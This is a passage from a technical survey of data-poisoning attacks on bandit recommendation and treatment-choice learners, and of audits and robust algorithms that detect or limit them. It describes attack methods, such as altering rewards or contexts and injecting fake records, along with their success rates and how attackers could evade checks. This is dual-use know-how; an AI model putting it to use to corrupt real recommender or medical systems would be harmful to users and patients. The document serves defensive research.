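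An attacker can achieve the same result by altering contexts. When LinUCB is about to pick another arm, the attacker multiplies the visitor's context by a large constant. LinUCB still picks that arm, but it pairs an ordinary reward with the enlarged context, and so underestimates what the arm would earn in a normal one. The attacker must know a positive lower limit on the target's reward and be able to predict the learner's pick. Thompson sampling makes its picks at random, and on artificial data this attack raised the share of picks from the target set only from 27% to 31%. On the two real datasets it raised the share to at least 97%.

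In Liu and Lai's action poisoning, the attacker replaces each non-target pick with either the target or the worst arm for that context, choosing the probabilities so that the average reward is slightly below the target's. The learner then learns that every other arm is slightly worse than the target in every context. The target must not be the worst arm in any context, because the attacker needs a worse one to substitute.

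In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng and colleagues attack a learner that doesn't use contexts by adding false records during the run. They prove that once a rival has N records and its average is far enough below the target's, UCB won't pick it again until about round $\exp(N\delta_0^2)$. The attacker chooses $\delta_0$, and a larger value requires a larger gap between the averages. With $\delta_0$ = 0.2 and a million rounds, the attacker waits until the learner has picked a rival 346 times, then adds a batch of the lowest possible rewards, which keeps the learner from picking that rival for the rest of the run. In the MovieLens test, the learner picked the target in 99.68% of rounds. When the researchers added the same false records at random times, it picked the target in only 0.02%.

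This attack needs only about log T false records for each rival because it relies on the target's true reward being well above the minimum, which leaves room to push the rivals below the target. With the settings of the MovieLens test, the published theorem's condition cannot hold for rewards between 0 and 1, since it would require a target reward above 5. It is enough for a weaker condition to hold when the attacker adds the records, and the test met that condition.

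Telikani and Gandomi attack neural contextual bandits, which use a neural network to predict rewards. Their attacker watches the learner's choices, builds a model that imitates them, and uses it to find small changes to the context that should make the learner pick a bad arm. The attacker can intervene in only a limited number of rounds, so it picks those that look most promising. On Yelp restaurant data, the attack succeeded 79% of the time against an ordinary neural UCB learner and 53% against one designed to resist corruption. The target can change from round to round, so these figures measure repeated diversions rather than one lasting choice. The guaranteed harm also grows in proportion to the number of attacked rounds.

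| Attack | What the attacker changes | Limit on the size of the attack | Target picked in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcelon and colleagues, rewards | Rewards of other arms | Order log² T for LinUCB | Over 94% on average, 77% in the worst case |
| Garcelon and colleagues, contexts | Contexts before other arms are picked | Order log³ T for LinUCB | 98% to 99.6% for LinUCB, with 30% of arms as targets |
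| Liu and Lai | The arm that produces the reward | Order log² T for LinUCB, or log³ T if the attacker must learn the arms' parameters | 83% to 98% |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | Adds false records | Order log T for each rival | 99.68% for UCB |
| Telikani and Gandomi | Contexts in selected rounds | A fixed number of rounds | 47% to 55% for a robust neural learner |

The limits in the table are in different units: total reward change, total context change, attacked rounds and added records. The last row's percentages almost certainly refer to attacked rounds only, because the attacker intervened in as few as 60 rounds and the standard run had 5,000.

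### Can a choice for one context last?

There seems to be no published analysis of an attack that adds false records to a contextual bandit's log and keeps the bandit choosing the same arm for one context as genuine data arrive. *Beyond Reward Suppression* deals with bandits without contexts, and Zeng and colleagues wrote in their earlier paper that extending false-data attacks to contextual bandits "remains open".

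Garcelon and colleagues describe the closest attack, which targets a single user. They call it offline, but the attacker changes that user's context at every visit, and the total perturbation grows in proportion to the number of visits. If the attacker stops, the learner receives the true context again.

The analysis without contexts also applies when articles have separate parameters and groups of visitors have nothing in common, like the sports and politics readers in the earlier example. Each group then effectively has its own bandit, and T is the number of that group's records. Suppose the target group accounts for 10,000 of a million records, and the site runs the UCB rule from the MovieLens test separately for each group. With ten articles and a nearly worthless target, the formula gives about 5,000 false records. That is far fewer than 124,000, but it is half of the group's records,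 and the formula is only a rough guide at such a large share.

A lasting attack on one context is much harder when contexts overlap. A learner without contexts stops picking a discredited rival arm, so it gets no new evidence about that arm. A contextual learner may avoid the rival for the target context but still pick it for many other people, whose genuine rewards also affect the learner's estimate for the target context. Zeng and colleagues discuss a similar problem in a learner without contexts that receives genuine feedback about a rival it hasn't picked. The number of false records can grow more slowly than T if this feedback does, but it may have to grow in proportion to T if the feedback does.

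The same reasoning suggests a limit for linear contextual bandits, though no one appears to have published it as a theorem. Suppose the learner keeps picking a rival arm for a fixed share of visitors whose contexts span all d dimensions. Genuine records of the rival then accumulate in every direction in proportion to T. If the false records are a vanishing share of T, their effect on the rival's estimate vanishes for every context, including the target. If the target context also keeps appearing, the learner's estimates will eventually show that the rival is better for it. To prevent this with few false records, the attacker would have to make the rival look worse for nearly all visitors, so that the learner almost stopped picking it, and the attack would no longer be confined to the target context.

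## Who can alter the records in recommendation and medicine, and what checks can find it

To force a choice, an attacker must get false rewards into the learner's data. Ma and colleagues consider an attacker who edits the stored log, but a reward passes through several systems before it reaches the log, and people can tamper with it in any of them. The checks that can find a false reward depend on where it entered.

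### From a click to the retraining job

A click on a news site goes from the visitor's browser to a program that matches it to the recorded display, and then into the log. The retraining job reads the log, or a table built from it.

| Stage | Who could alter the reward | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor's browser | Fake visitors, or a seller or publisher who pays them | Click on an article that doesn't interest them |
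| Matching clicks to displays | Engineers, an outside supplier, an intruder | Add clicks, drop them or credit them to the wrong article |
| Stored log | Database staff, an intruder | Rewrite rewards, as Ma and colleagues assume |
| Table for retraining | Data engineers, an intruder | Change the table and leave the log intact |

Outsiders can reach only the first stage. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng and colleagues give the example of an app that recommends restaurants. An outsider can't keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real customers, but can register fake accounts and use them to rate any restaurant, including one the app never recommended to those accounts.

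Faking clicks is harder if the site accepts only clicks that match a recorded display, because the fake visitor must first be shown the target article. In Yahoo's data, each visitor saw one of 20 articles at random. The largest of the three Yahoo attacks used 82 false clicks on one article, and collecting that many would take about 1,640 fake visits, equal to a fifth of the visits in the whole log, which covered only about six minutes. The fake visitors would also need descriptions similar to the target context. On a site that runs its own bandit, they would see the lowest-scoring article even less often than one visit in 20.

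Insiders and intruders avoid these difficulties because they can edit the records of real visitors. But no one seems to have published a case of someone rewriting a bandit's stored rewards. The documented manipulation comes from sellers who pay for false feedback.

### Bought reviews on Amazon

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, found that sellers of a wide array of products buy Amazon reviews through large private groups on Facebook and other sites. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, a follow-up by He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), found about 23 such groups active on a typical day in 2020, with an average of 16,000 members and 568 review requests a day in each group. A seller posts a picture of a product, and a reviewer buys it on Amazon and leaves a five-star review. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal, sometimes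 with a commission, in exchange for a review realistic enough to get past Amazon's filters.

The researchers saw only positive reviews being bought. They suggest that a negative review of a competitor costs more, because the buyer has to pay full price for the competitor's product, and helps less, because the lost sales may go to many other products. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues cite the trade in positive reviews as a reason to study attacks that promote the target arm directly.

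Their cost measure is the number of false records, so it counts praise and criticism as equally expensive. If a bad record about a rival costs c times as much as a good one about the target, two thirds of the money in the cheapest attack for their hardest case still goes to praise. The attack then uses 2c good records for every bad one, instead of two. This follows from minimizing their cost formula with the second term multiplied by c.

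He et al. studied ratings that shoppers read, not rewards that train a bandit, but their work shows that sellers buy false feedback on a large scale and that these purchases leave traces. They collected about 1,500 products whose sellers had asked for reviews in the groups, along with 2,714 competing products, and linked any two products that shared reviewers. The products with bought reviews formed tight clusters because their sellers relied on the same small pool of paid reviewers.

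A classifier that used only these links correctly sorted 82% of products it hadn't seen, and one that also used text, images and other data correctly sorted 86%. Sellers can easily change the wording of fake reviews, but to avoid sharing reviewers they would need a much larger pool of people willing to write them.

If few products had bought reviews, many of the classifier's flags would still be wrong. The full version flagged 83% of the products with bought reviews and 12% of the comparison products. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 products had bought reviews, it would flag about 42 of them and about 113 others.

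He and colleagues also grouped 65,000 home and kitchen products without using any known cases. Two groups with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of the suspected buyers. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers' own classifier had flagged the suspects, and it relied heavily on the same links as the grouping.

Regulators and other outsiders can rarely see the private data that platforms use to find fake reviews (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*).

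This kind of network analysis would find nothing in the Yahoo attack, because an intruder created the false clicks by editing real visitors' records and used no paid accounts.

### From a patient to a treatment policy

Ma and colleagues name medical treatment as an application of contextual bandits, but they tested their attack only on synthetic data and Yahoo's news data. No one appears to have published a test of offline reward poisoning on a bandit that chooses treatments, but descriptions of mobile health trials show where someone could change a patient's reward.

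*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes how data reached the learning program in Oralytics, the toothbrushing trial. The toothbrush's sensor data went through an outside provider to a central server, which processed and stored them before passing them to the program for its weekly update. Data about app use also came from an outside developer. The team responsible for the learning program therefore had no control over much of the data processing.

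The same paper describes MiWaves, a 2024 trial of an app that helps people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. The trial had 122 participants, each for 30 days. Its program retrained daily on data straight from the app. The context included participants' self-reported cannabis use, and the reward measured how much they engaged with the app and its suggestions. No outside company handled these data, but participants could influence them directly, for example by opening the app without intending to follow its advice.

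| Who | What they could change | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Self-reports, app use, who uses the device | Pleasing the researchers, or getting fewer prompts |
| Device makers and data processors | Sensor readings and the scores calculated from them | Making their product look effective |
| Clinicians and trial staff | Recorded outcomes | Favouring a treatment they believe in or profit from |
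| Intruders | Any database they can enter | Sabotage, or payment from a competitor |

These motives are only possibilities. The monitoring systems in the two trials detected faults such as exhausted memory, database timeouts and failed communication, and Trella and colleagues report no tampering. Each participant also had limited influence. In Oralytics, one person supplied roughly one record in 79, whereas someone at the data provider could have changed every record.

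The closest medical experiment is in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024). Off-policy evaluation uses records collected under one treatment policy to estimate how well patients would do under another. A hospital might use this estimate to decide whether to adopt a policy, so an attacker who distorts it could get a good policy rejected or a bad one approved.

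Lobo and colleagues used simulated cancer and HIV patients. For cancer, four numbers describe the tumour and the choice is whether to give chemotherapy. For HIV, six numbers describe the patient and there are four treatments. The attacker knows the evaluation method and all the data, and can change a limited share of records by a limited amount. The attacker estimates how strongly each record affects the evaluation result and changes the most influential ones.

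In one HIV test, the attacker altered 5% of the records by at most half the typical distance between two patients' descriptions. The error in the estimated value of a near-optimal policy was 334% for a method that fits a model of long-term outcomes and 118% for a method that combines such a model with weighted records. Three methods that only reweight the records had errors below 2%. In the cancer simulation, none of the summarized errors exceeded 11% for any method. The damage from an attack therefore depends heavily on the evaluation method and the data.

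Their framework allows changes to rewards, but all the experiments changed the patients' descriptions. They measured errors in an estimate, not changes in the treatment a learner picks. The results therefore show that medical evaluation can be fragile, but they do not show how hard it would be to force a chosen treatment for a chosen patient.

Recent medical work doesn't fill this gap. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025) proposes contextual bandits for choosing treatments in early trials, and using them there would make the gap more pressing. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) studies inputs altered at the moment of decision, not rewards altered in a stored log.

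### Signed logs and independent copies

An append-only log lets programs add records but not change old ones. To make tampering detectable, engineers can store a short fingerprint with each record, calculated from that record and the previous fingerprint. If someone later changes a reward, the stored fingerprints no longer match from that record onward. If the server also signs the fingerprints with a secret key, an intruder without the key can't forge replacements.

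If Yahoo's server had signed the rewards when it recorded them, a check just before retraining would have detected each of the three attacks. The check would fail if even one reward had been changed, so the number of false clicks wouldn't matter.

Late rewards make tampering harder to detect, because changing a default 0 to 1 when a real click arrives looks the same as adding a false click. The log should therefore store a late click as a new signed event instead of overwriting the old reward.

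An informed attacker would change the reward before the server signs it, steal the signing key, or alter the retraining table after the signatures are checked. Altering the table fails if the retraining job verifies the signed records and builds the table itself. Signatures cannot detect a fake visitor, because the server correctly records the visitor's click.

A similar check compares the log with an independent copy. In both mobile health trials, the central server and the learning program kept separate databases, and Trella and colleagues recommend checking that all components have saved consistent data. To avoid detection, an intruder would have to alter both databases in the same way. But if the sensor company sent false readings, both databases would contain them and the comparison would not reveal them.

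Computers can compare two complete copies record by record, but finding the true reward sometimes costs money, for example when someone has to phone a patient. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) studies learners that can pay to see the true reward in rounds they choose. Verifying every round would remove the effect of an attack, so the paper examines how few verifications are enough.

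For the Yahoo attacks, the number of checks needed depends on which records the auditor samples. The table shows how many checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false click, assuming about 250 real clicks among 8,000 records.

| | Most frequent context | Middle context | Least frequent context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks if sampling from all records | about 290 | about 2,260 | about 1,170 |
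| Checks if sampling only from recorded clicks | 11 | 73 | 39 |

Checking only recorded clicks is much more efficient because the attacks only added clicks. An attacker who expected such a check could instead delete real clicks on rival articles. Because there are so few real clicks to delete, this would probably take more changes and might not put the target article first.

### Click rates by article

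The largest Yahoo attack is estimated to have raised the target article's click rate from about 3% to 24%, which puts its clicks about 23 standard deviations above the expected number. The excess was about 5.4 standard deviations in the attack on the least frequent context and only 2.6 in the attack on the middle context. With 20 articles, chance alone will sometimes produce an excess of 2.6 standard deviations. Articles also differ in real popularity, so an auditor would need to know an article's past click rate or wait for new data.

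The attacker could keep an article's overall click rate constant by removing a real click from a dissimilar visitor for every false click added for a similar one. In Yahoo's data, this could hide the attack that used nine false clicks but not the one that used 82, because the target article had only about 12 real clicks to remove.

Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose a more formal test for bandits without contexts. It checks whether all of an arm's rewards could have come from one unchanging distribution. After n rewards, the test draws a band around the arm's running average with half-width

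$$\beta(n)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{\pi^2Kn^2}{3\delta}},$$

where K is the number of arms and σ measures the noise. If no single value lies inside all the bands drawn so far for an arm, the test reports an attack. Without an attack, the probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ.

The test suits attacks on a running learner. These attacks typically lower the rewards of every arm except the target. If an early genuine reward is high enough, it sets a band that later, lowered rewards can't match. Wang and colleagues prove that in such cases, an attacker who makes a UCB learner pick the target nearly always, while changing the rewards by only a small total amount, has a substantial chance of being detected. If the first arm's first reward is low, a stealthier attack can succeed.

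The test would have missed the Yahoo attacks. Visitors similar to the target presumably arrived throughout the six minutes, so the false clicks would be spread over the log and the running average would show no sudden change. Even a log with 400 unaltered records followed by 400 altered ones would pass. With σ = 1/2, K = 20 and δ = 0.05, the band is 3% plus or minus 15 percentage points after 400 records and 13.5% plus or minus 11 points after 800, so the two bands overlap. Comparing the two halves directly would show a difference of about nine standard errors.

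A test could also look for suspicious users instead of suspicious arms. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) notes that none of the earlier work it reviews on linear bandits with corrupted rewards tried to detect corrupted users while the learner was running. For the Yahoo attack, looking for suspicious users would be as uninformative as studying shared reviewers, because the clicks belonged to real visitors.

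### Clusters around one context

The Yahoo attacks left a much clearer pattern among similar visitors. They flipped the non-clicks with the most influence on the target context, so every record of the target article above some level of influence contains a click.

An auditor could look for this by sorting each article's records by their influence on each logged context. In the smallest attack, at least nine records in a row in the sorted list would be clicks. At a real click rate of 3%, the chance that nine given visits all produce clicks is about 2 in 100 trillion. Checking all 8,000 logged contexts against all 20 articles would take 160,000 comparisons, far too few to make such a run likely by chance.

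This check works because the attacker changed as few records as possible. An attacker who knew about it would spread false clicks over a wider group, perhaps giving a click to a third of similar visitors instead of all of them. Each false click would then have less influence on average, so the attacker would need more of them, which would raise the article's overall click rate. The attacker therefore has to balance the risk of detection by this check against the risk of detection by a check on the overall click rate.

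A moderate cluster is also hard to interpret, because personalized recommendation depends on some articles appealing much more to some groups than to others. And a cluster doesn't show which context the attacker targeted. The false clicks used to target Yahoo's most frequent and least frequent contexts overlapped because both attacks promoted the same article.

Altered records can be even harder to find in medical data. Lobo and colleagues ran two standard outlier detectors on their altered data. An isolation forest flags records that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, and the local outlier factor flags records in sparser regions than their neighbours. The table gives the results for attacks on the method that combines an outcome model with weighted records.

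| Simulation | Program | Altered records flagged | Genuine records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Isolation forest | 100% | 26% |
| Cancer | Local outlier factor | 2% | 5% |
| HIV | Isolation forest | 47% | 16% |
| HIV | Local outlier factor | 8% | 7% |

The cancer data had 15,000 records, of which 750 were altered. The isolation forest flagged all 750 but also about 3,700 genuine records, so five of every six flags were false. The local outlier factor did worse than flagging records at random. Neither program used any information about how the attack worked, and a check designed for a particular attack might do better.

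### Choices before and after retraining

Ma and colleagues suggest that a defender could detect an attack from its side effects. Before deploying a retrained model, the site would run the old and new models on the same sample of visitors and count how many choices differ. In two of the three Yahoo attacks, about half the choices would differ.

That figure means little on its own because Ma and colleagues don't report how many choices change after an honest retraining. Articles with nearly equal click rates may often swap places as new data arrive. A better sign of poisoning would be a large share of visitors moving to one article that had scored last for many of them. An attacker could avoid this sign by choosing a target context where the attack has small side effects, adding conditions that protect other visitors' choices, or spreading the change over several retrainings.

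The site should also evaluate the new model on separate data that the attacker couldn't alter. In an off-policy evaluation on the altered log, the false clicks would inflate the promoted article's estimated click rate and make the attacker's policy look best.

New clicks provide such data once the model is running. After the largest attack, the model would predict clicks on about a quarter of the target article's showings, averaged over its logged visitors. If the real rate was still 3%, 100 showings to similar visitors would bring about three clicks instead of 24. The smallest attack raised the predicted rate by only about two percentage points, and reliably detecting that difference would take around 900 showings. A busy site could collect either number of showings within minutes, but the attacker might alter the new rewards too.

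### Slow and scarce outcomes in medicine

A hospital can't collect 900 outcomes in minutes. Suppose treatment A has succeeded in 15 of 40 patients and treatment B in 17 of 40. Changing three of A's failures to successes puts A ahead, and the learner then picks A because the two treatments have equal exploration bonuses. The change raises A's success rate from 37.5% to 45%, which is less than one standard deviation of the chance variation for 40 patients, so no test of success rates could reliably distinguish this attack from luck.

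Delayed outcomes make the problem worse. If success means surviving for a year, comparing predicted and actual outcomes takes at least a year, and more patients receive the wrong treatment in the meantime. Learners can use earlier measurements as rewards, such as a scan or a blood test, but someone could alter those too. Patients also miss appointments and devices fail, so gaps and corrections in the records are normal.

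The monitoring that Trella and colleagues describe mostly addresses such ordinary faults. It sorts problems by severity and sends automatic emails about the serious ones. If the program can't choose a prompt properly, it can choose at random with a probability fixed in advance. If a record is malformed, the program leaves it out of the update, or postpones the update if necessary. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that failures can spread quickly and silently without dedicated monitoring, and recommends monitoring and backup procedures so that researchers can reconstruct the system's decisions.

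A false but plausible reward would probably pass these checks. Excluding malformed records could help an attacker, who could damage the record of an unwelcome outcome instead of inventing a believable replacement. Investigators would therefore need to count the excluded records by treatment and, where they can still recover it, by outcome.

Clinical trials already have people who can check the data against sources outside the database. Trella and colleagues list data and safety monitoring boards, which oversee participants' safety and data quality, and source data verification, in which staff compare trial data with the original records. A reviewer can phone a patient, reread a scan or ask a clinician why an outcome changed. In a trial of 80 patients, staff could check every outcome, which partly makes up for the weakness of statistical tests on small samples.

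Recommendation systems have too many records for people to check them all, so people have to investigate the cases that automatic checks select. According to RIT's *Saunders College professors co-author study on detecting fake Amazon reviews*, Amazon says it has more than 12,000 employees who look for fraud. People can also find evidence that isn't in the logs. The study's researchers knew which products had bought reviews because research assistants visited the Facebook groups where sellers requested them.

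Reviewers can hold back a suspicious update and keep the old policy running while they investigate. The delay may do little harm on a news site, since a linear bandit can perform well even when it is rarely retrained. In a medical trial, it could deprive patients of a better treatment if the suspicion is wrong.

Punishing the apparent beneficiary also lets attackers frame their rivals. Sherry He and colleagues warn that if Amazon banned every seller whose products had fake reviews, sellers could buy fake reviews for their competitors to get them banned. They suggest lowering a suspected product's search position instead. If a bandit's operator discards suspicious records, an attacker could similarly add obviously fake successes for a rival arm so that the operator throws out the arm's genuine successes too.

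## Learning rules that limit what altered rewards can do

An audit can miss altered rewards, so an operator may also want to know how much damage the missed ones could do. For the learners that Ma and colleagues attack, the operator can calculate this for any single choice. Other defences change the learning rule to limit the effect that an attacker with limited means can have.

### How many altered rewards a choice can withstand

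Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for some context the learner picks arm a, whose UCB score exceeds arm b's by a gap g. Altering one reward moves an arm's score by at most the size of that record's influence. The operator can therefore list the influences of both arms' records, ignore their signs, sort them from largest to smallest, and add them up until the total exceeds the gap:

$$k_b=\min\Big\{k:\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}|p|_{(i)}>g\Big\},$$

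where $|p|_{(i)}$ is the i-th largest influence. Nobody can put b ahead of a by altering fewer than $k_b$ rewards. The smallest such number over all the rivals is the count for the choice. No one seems to have published this check for contextual bandits. It is a new derivation, which puts the attacker's method of sorting flips by influence to a defender's use.

In the two-arm example with eight records, the gap is 0.75 and each relevant record has an influence of 1/4, so the count is 4, which is also the true minimum.

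In other logs the count can be too low, because it may include impossible changes, such as lowering a reward that is already 0. The operator can make the count exact by replacing each influence with the most that the record could contribute to closing the gap. For example, if a record of the leading arm has a positive influence p and a reward y, lowering the reward to 0 narrows the gap by py.

The check also works on a log that someone has already altered. Suppose the current log produces a choice with a count of 10. If an attacker altered fewer than 10 rewards, restoring them could not reverse the choice, so the genuine log would have produced the same choice.

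An attacker who changes as little as possible leaves the target arm barely ahead, so the forced choice usually has a low count. In the two-arm example, the smallest attack on clicks leaves B ahead by 0.25, and altering two rewards would reverse the choice again. Choices learned from unaltered rewards also have low counts when the arms are nearly equal, so a low count is a reason to audit a choice but not evidence of an attack.

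Longer logs give higher counts. If a site has shown each of two articles 10,000 times to the same kind of visitor, with click rates of 4% and 3%, the count is about 100. For the two treatments that succeeded in 17 and 15 of 40 patients, the count is 3. In Yahoo's log, the counts at the three target contexts were at most 82, 9 and 19, because attacks of those sizes changed the choices.

The count doesn't cover added records or altered contexts, and it is useless if rewards have no limits.

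An operator could build a learning rule on this check. Suppose the operator believes that an attacker can alter at most C rewards in the log. After each retraining, the site moves a group of visitors to a new arm only if the new choice has a count above C. The genuine log would then have supported every such move. The site would learn more slowly under this rule. With C = 100, it could act on the difference between click rates of 4% and 3% only after about 10,000 showings of each article. It would also have to show articles at random occasionally, or the better one might never collect enough showings. The rule also can't correct a choice that was already wrong when the site adopted the rule.

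### Robust regression

Ridge regression squares each prediction error, so a record with a very large error strongly influences the estimate. Two standard methods limit this influence. Huber regression squares errors only up to a threshold and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size. Trimmed regression leaves out a fixed share of the records, choosing those with the largest errors. Either method would help if an attacker changed a reading time from two minutes to 10,000.

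Robust estimators do little against the 2018 attack on rewards that can take any value, because that attack imitates a shift in the arm's parameter vector and leaves the prediction errors unchanged. Without a ridge penalty, Huber and trimmed regression choose their estimates using only these errors, so the estimates shift by the same vector. This moves the estimate for the target context by at least as much as the attacker planned. The attacker might have to adjust the size of the attack slightly, because a robust estimator can start from a different gap between the arms.

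Clicks cause the opposite problem, because genuine clicks look like errors. If an article's click rate is 3%, a model that predicts this rate is off by 0.03 on a non-click and by 0.97 on a click. A trimmed regression that leaves out 5% of the records could discard every genuine click and estimate a click rate of zero for every article.

### Giving uncertain records less weight

In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) reduce the effect of altered rewards by weighting each record according to its context. In their setting, the attacker sees each round's arm and reward before changing the reward. The corruption budget C limits the total absolute change over all T rounds, so when rewards are clicks, C limits the number of flips.

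Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, is a version of OFUL that gives record i the weight

$$w_i=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{x_i^\top V_i^{-1}x_i}}\right\}.$$

Here $V_i$ is the weighted matrix built from the earlier records, and τ is a threshold set by the operator. The same square root appears in the exploration bonus. A record therefore gets full weight if the learner has plenty of data on similar contexts, and less if its context is unusual.

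Changing the reward of record i by $c_i$ moves the estimate for a context x by at most

$$w_i\,|c_i|\,\sqrt{x_i^\top V^{-1}x_i}\,\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}\ \le\ \tau\,|c_i|\,\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}.$$

All the changes together move it by at most τC times the last square root. With τ = √d/C, this is √d times the square root, about the same as the allowance OFUL already makes for noise. A small increase in the exploration bonus is therefore enough to account for the whole attack. The bound depends only on the sizes of the changes, so it also holds when an attacker edits the stored log.

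Without the weights, one unusual record can have a much larger effect, and the bonus has to grow by an amount proportional to C. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) took this unweighted approach. A larger bonus means more exploration in every round, so the corruption multiplies the regret instead of adding to it. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Wang and Singh, 2024) uses the same weights as CW-OFUL but makes each choice by drawing a random parameter vector around the weighted estimate. The table compares the regret bounds for six dimensions and a million rounds when the learner knows the budget, ignoring constants and logarithms.

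| Algorithm | Form of the bound | No flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFUL with a larger bonus | d√T + dC√T | 6,000 | 606,000 |
| CW-OFUL | d√T + dC | 6,000 | 6,600 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | d√(dT) + d√d C | 14,700 | 16,200 |

No algorithm can improve on CW-OFUL's bound in general, except by logarithmic factors. But the weights also slow learning about new kinds of visitors. Suppose τ = 0.1, roughly the setting for six dimensions and 25 flips, and λ = 1. If a new group shares no features with other visitors, its first 180 records for an article count only as much as about 99 unweighted ones.

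An operator who doesn't know the budget can set τ for a budget of √T, which is 1,000 flips in a million rounds. The regret bound stays at order d√T up to that many flips and fails beyond it. He et al. prove that every algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean data has this limit. They note that an algorithm with higher regret on clean data, such as $T^{0.75}$, might tolerate more corruption. Over a million rounds, its regret would be of order 32,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring the dimension.

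The learner can't easily discover the right corruption budget as it goes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* that versions of a learner tuned to different budgets may recommend different arms, but the log records a reward only for the arm the learner picked. They study a harder problem, where each choice also uses up a resource such as advertising money and the attacker can falsify the recorded costs. Given a valid limit Γ on the corruption, their method has regret of order $T^{2/3}+\Gamma T^{1/3}$ if it explores at random, which is 10,000 + 100Γ for a million rounds. Without random exploration, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}+\Gamma$, but only if the learner's choices produce informative data.

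### Why weighting doesn't stop a forced choice

CW-OFUL's weights depend on the contexts and not on the rewards, so its scores are still linear in the rewards and the 2018 attack is still a quadratic programme. The attacker only has to replace each record's influence with the weighted version, $w_i x_i^\top V^{-1}x^*$.

Weighting can even make a particular choice easier to reverse. If the learner in the two-arm example applies these weights to each arm separately with τ = 0.5, the three relevant records of each arm have influences of about 0.18, 0.22 and 0.26 instead of 0.25 each, and A leads by 0.65. Flipping the third relevant reward of both arms and the second of either arm moves the gap by 0.73, which is enough to reverse the choice with three flips instead of the four needed under ridge regression.

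If the corruption stays within the budget, the weights keep the best arm's score at or above its true expected reward with high probability. The learner therefore keeps returning to that arm until genuine rewards show that it is best. This limits the loss over a long run, but the attacker can still decide what the learner picks immediately after retraining.

### Regret bounds and rare contexts

A bound on total regret only weakly limits the loss for any one kind of person. With six dimensions and a million rounds, a bound of order d√T allows about 6,000 lost clicks even without an attack, ignoring constants, and the true allowance may be larger. CW-OFUL uses one parameter vector for all arms, so 20 articles with separate six-number vectors would need a combined vector of 120 numbers, which raises the figure to 120,000.

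The most frequent of the three target contexts in the Yahoo test would appear about 34,000 times in a million visits, the middle one about 650 times and the rarest about six times. If an attacker made all these visitors see an article that earned five fewer clicks per hundred visits than the best one, the site would lose about 1,700 clicks from the most frequent context, 32 from the middle one and less than one from the rarest. All three losses are well within an allowance of 6,000 clicks.

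Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, prove that an attack can have a lasting effect without increasing the regret. They consider two arms that are equally good for some range of contexts, such as two video creators who appeal equally to certain viewers. By altering early rewards, an attacker with a budget that grows only as a power of log T can make their non-linear learner favour one creator for the rest of the run. This doesn't reduce the platform's reward from these viewers, but the other creator loses much of the audience.

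A separate bound for each context would be more useful. *Taming the Monster Every Context* proves one for a family of learners that choose at random in a controlled way, and suggests that it might help to guarantee the quality of treatment for every patient. But the bound for a context includes the squared error of the reward estimate at that context, which an attacker increases by altering the records of similar people. The paper also bounds total regret when an adversary corrupts the rewards in C of T rounds. For linear rewards in d dimensions, this bound is of order √(TdC) when C is large. With six dimensions, a million rounds and 100 flipped rewards, that is about 24,000.

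Zhang and Wang come closest to protecting a rare context. They require that the learner give one arm a higher probability than another only if its true expected reward is higher. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, this must hold for every context and round. Their linear algorithm starts by picking arms at random. Afterwards, it treats two arms as tied if their estimated rewards differ by less than a threshold, groups arms connected by a chain of ties, and picks at random from the group containing the arm with the highest estimated reward. To resist an attack with a known budget C, it lengthens the random phase in proportion to C and raises the threshold in round t by an amount proportional to C/t. Its regret is then of order log²T + C, and no algorithm that meets the same requirement can achieve a lower order.

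An attacker who stays within the budget can't make this learner prefer a worse arm for any visitor. The attacker may still keep a worse arm in the leading group for a while, where it gets the same share of visitors as the best arm.

The theorem also requires every arm to be clearly the best for some share of visitors, so it doesn't cover a worthless article that a dishonest seller might want to promote. The random phase it requires can also be impractically long. Suppose there are 20 articles, each context consists of six numbers between −1 and 1, and each article beats the others by five percentage points among the visitors it suits best. Even with the most favourable values for everything else, the published formula requires about 61 million random picks for each flipped click in the budget. In the paper's simulations, the budget was 200 and the whole run had 10,000 rounds, so the random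 phase must have been much shorter than the theorem requires.

### How an online attack can defeat every ordinary learner

Liu and Shroff describe their online attack as the first proof that no good bandit algorithm can withstand online poisoning. Their assumptions differ from those behind the guarantees above, which explains the apparent contradiction.

Their attacker watches a learner that ignores contexts and records every genuine reward before altering it. When the learner picks an arm a other than the target, the attacker lowers its reward by

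$$\max\{0,\ \hat\mu_a-\hat\mu_{a^*}+\beta(N_a)+\beta(N_{a^*})\}.$$

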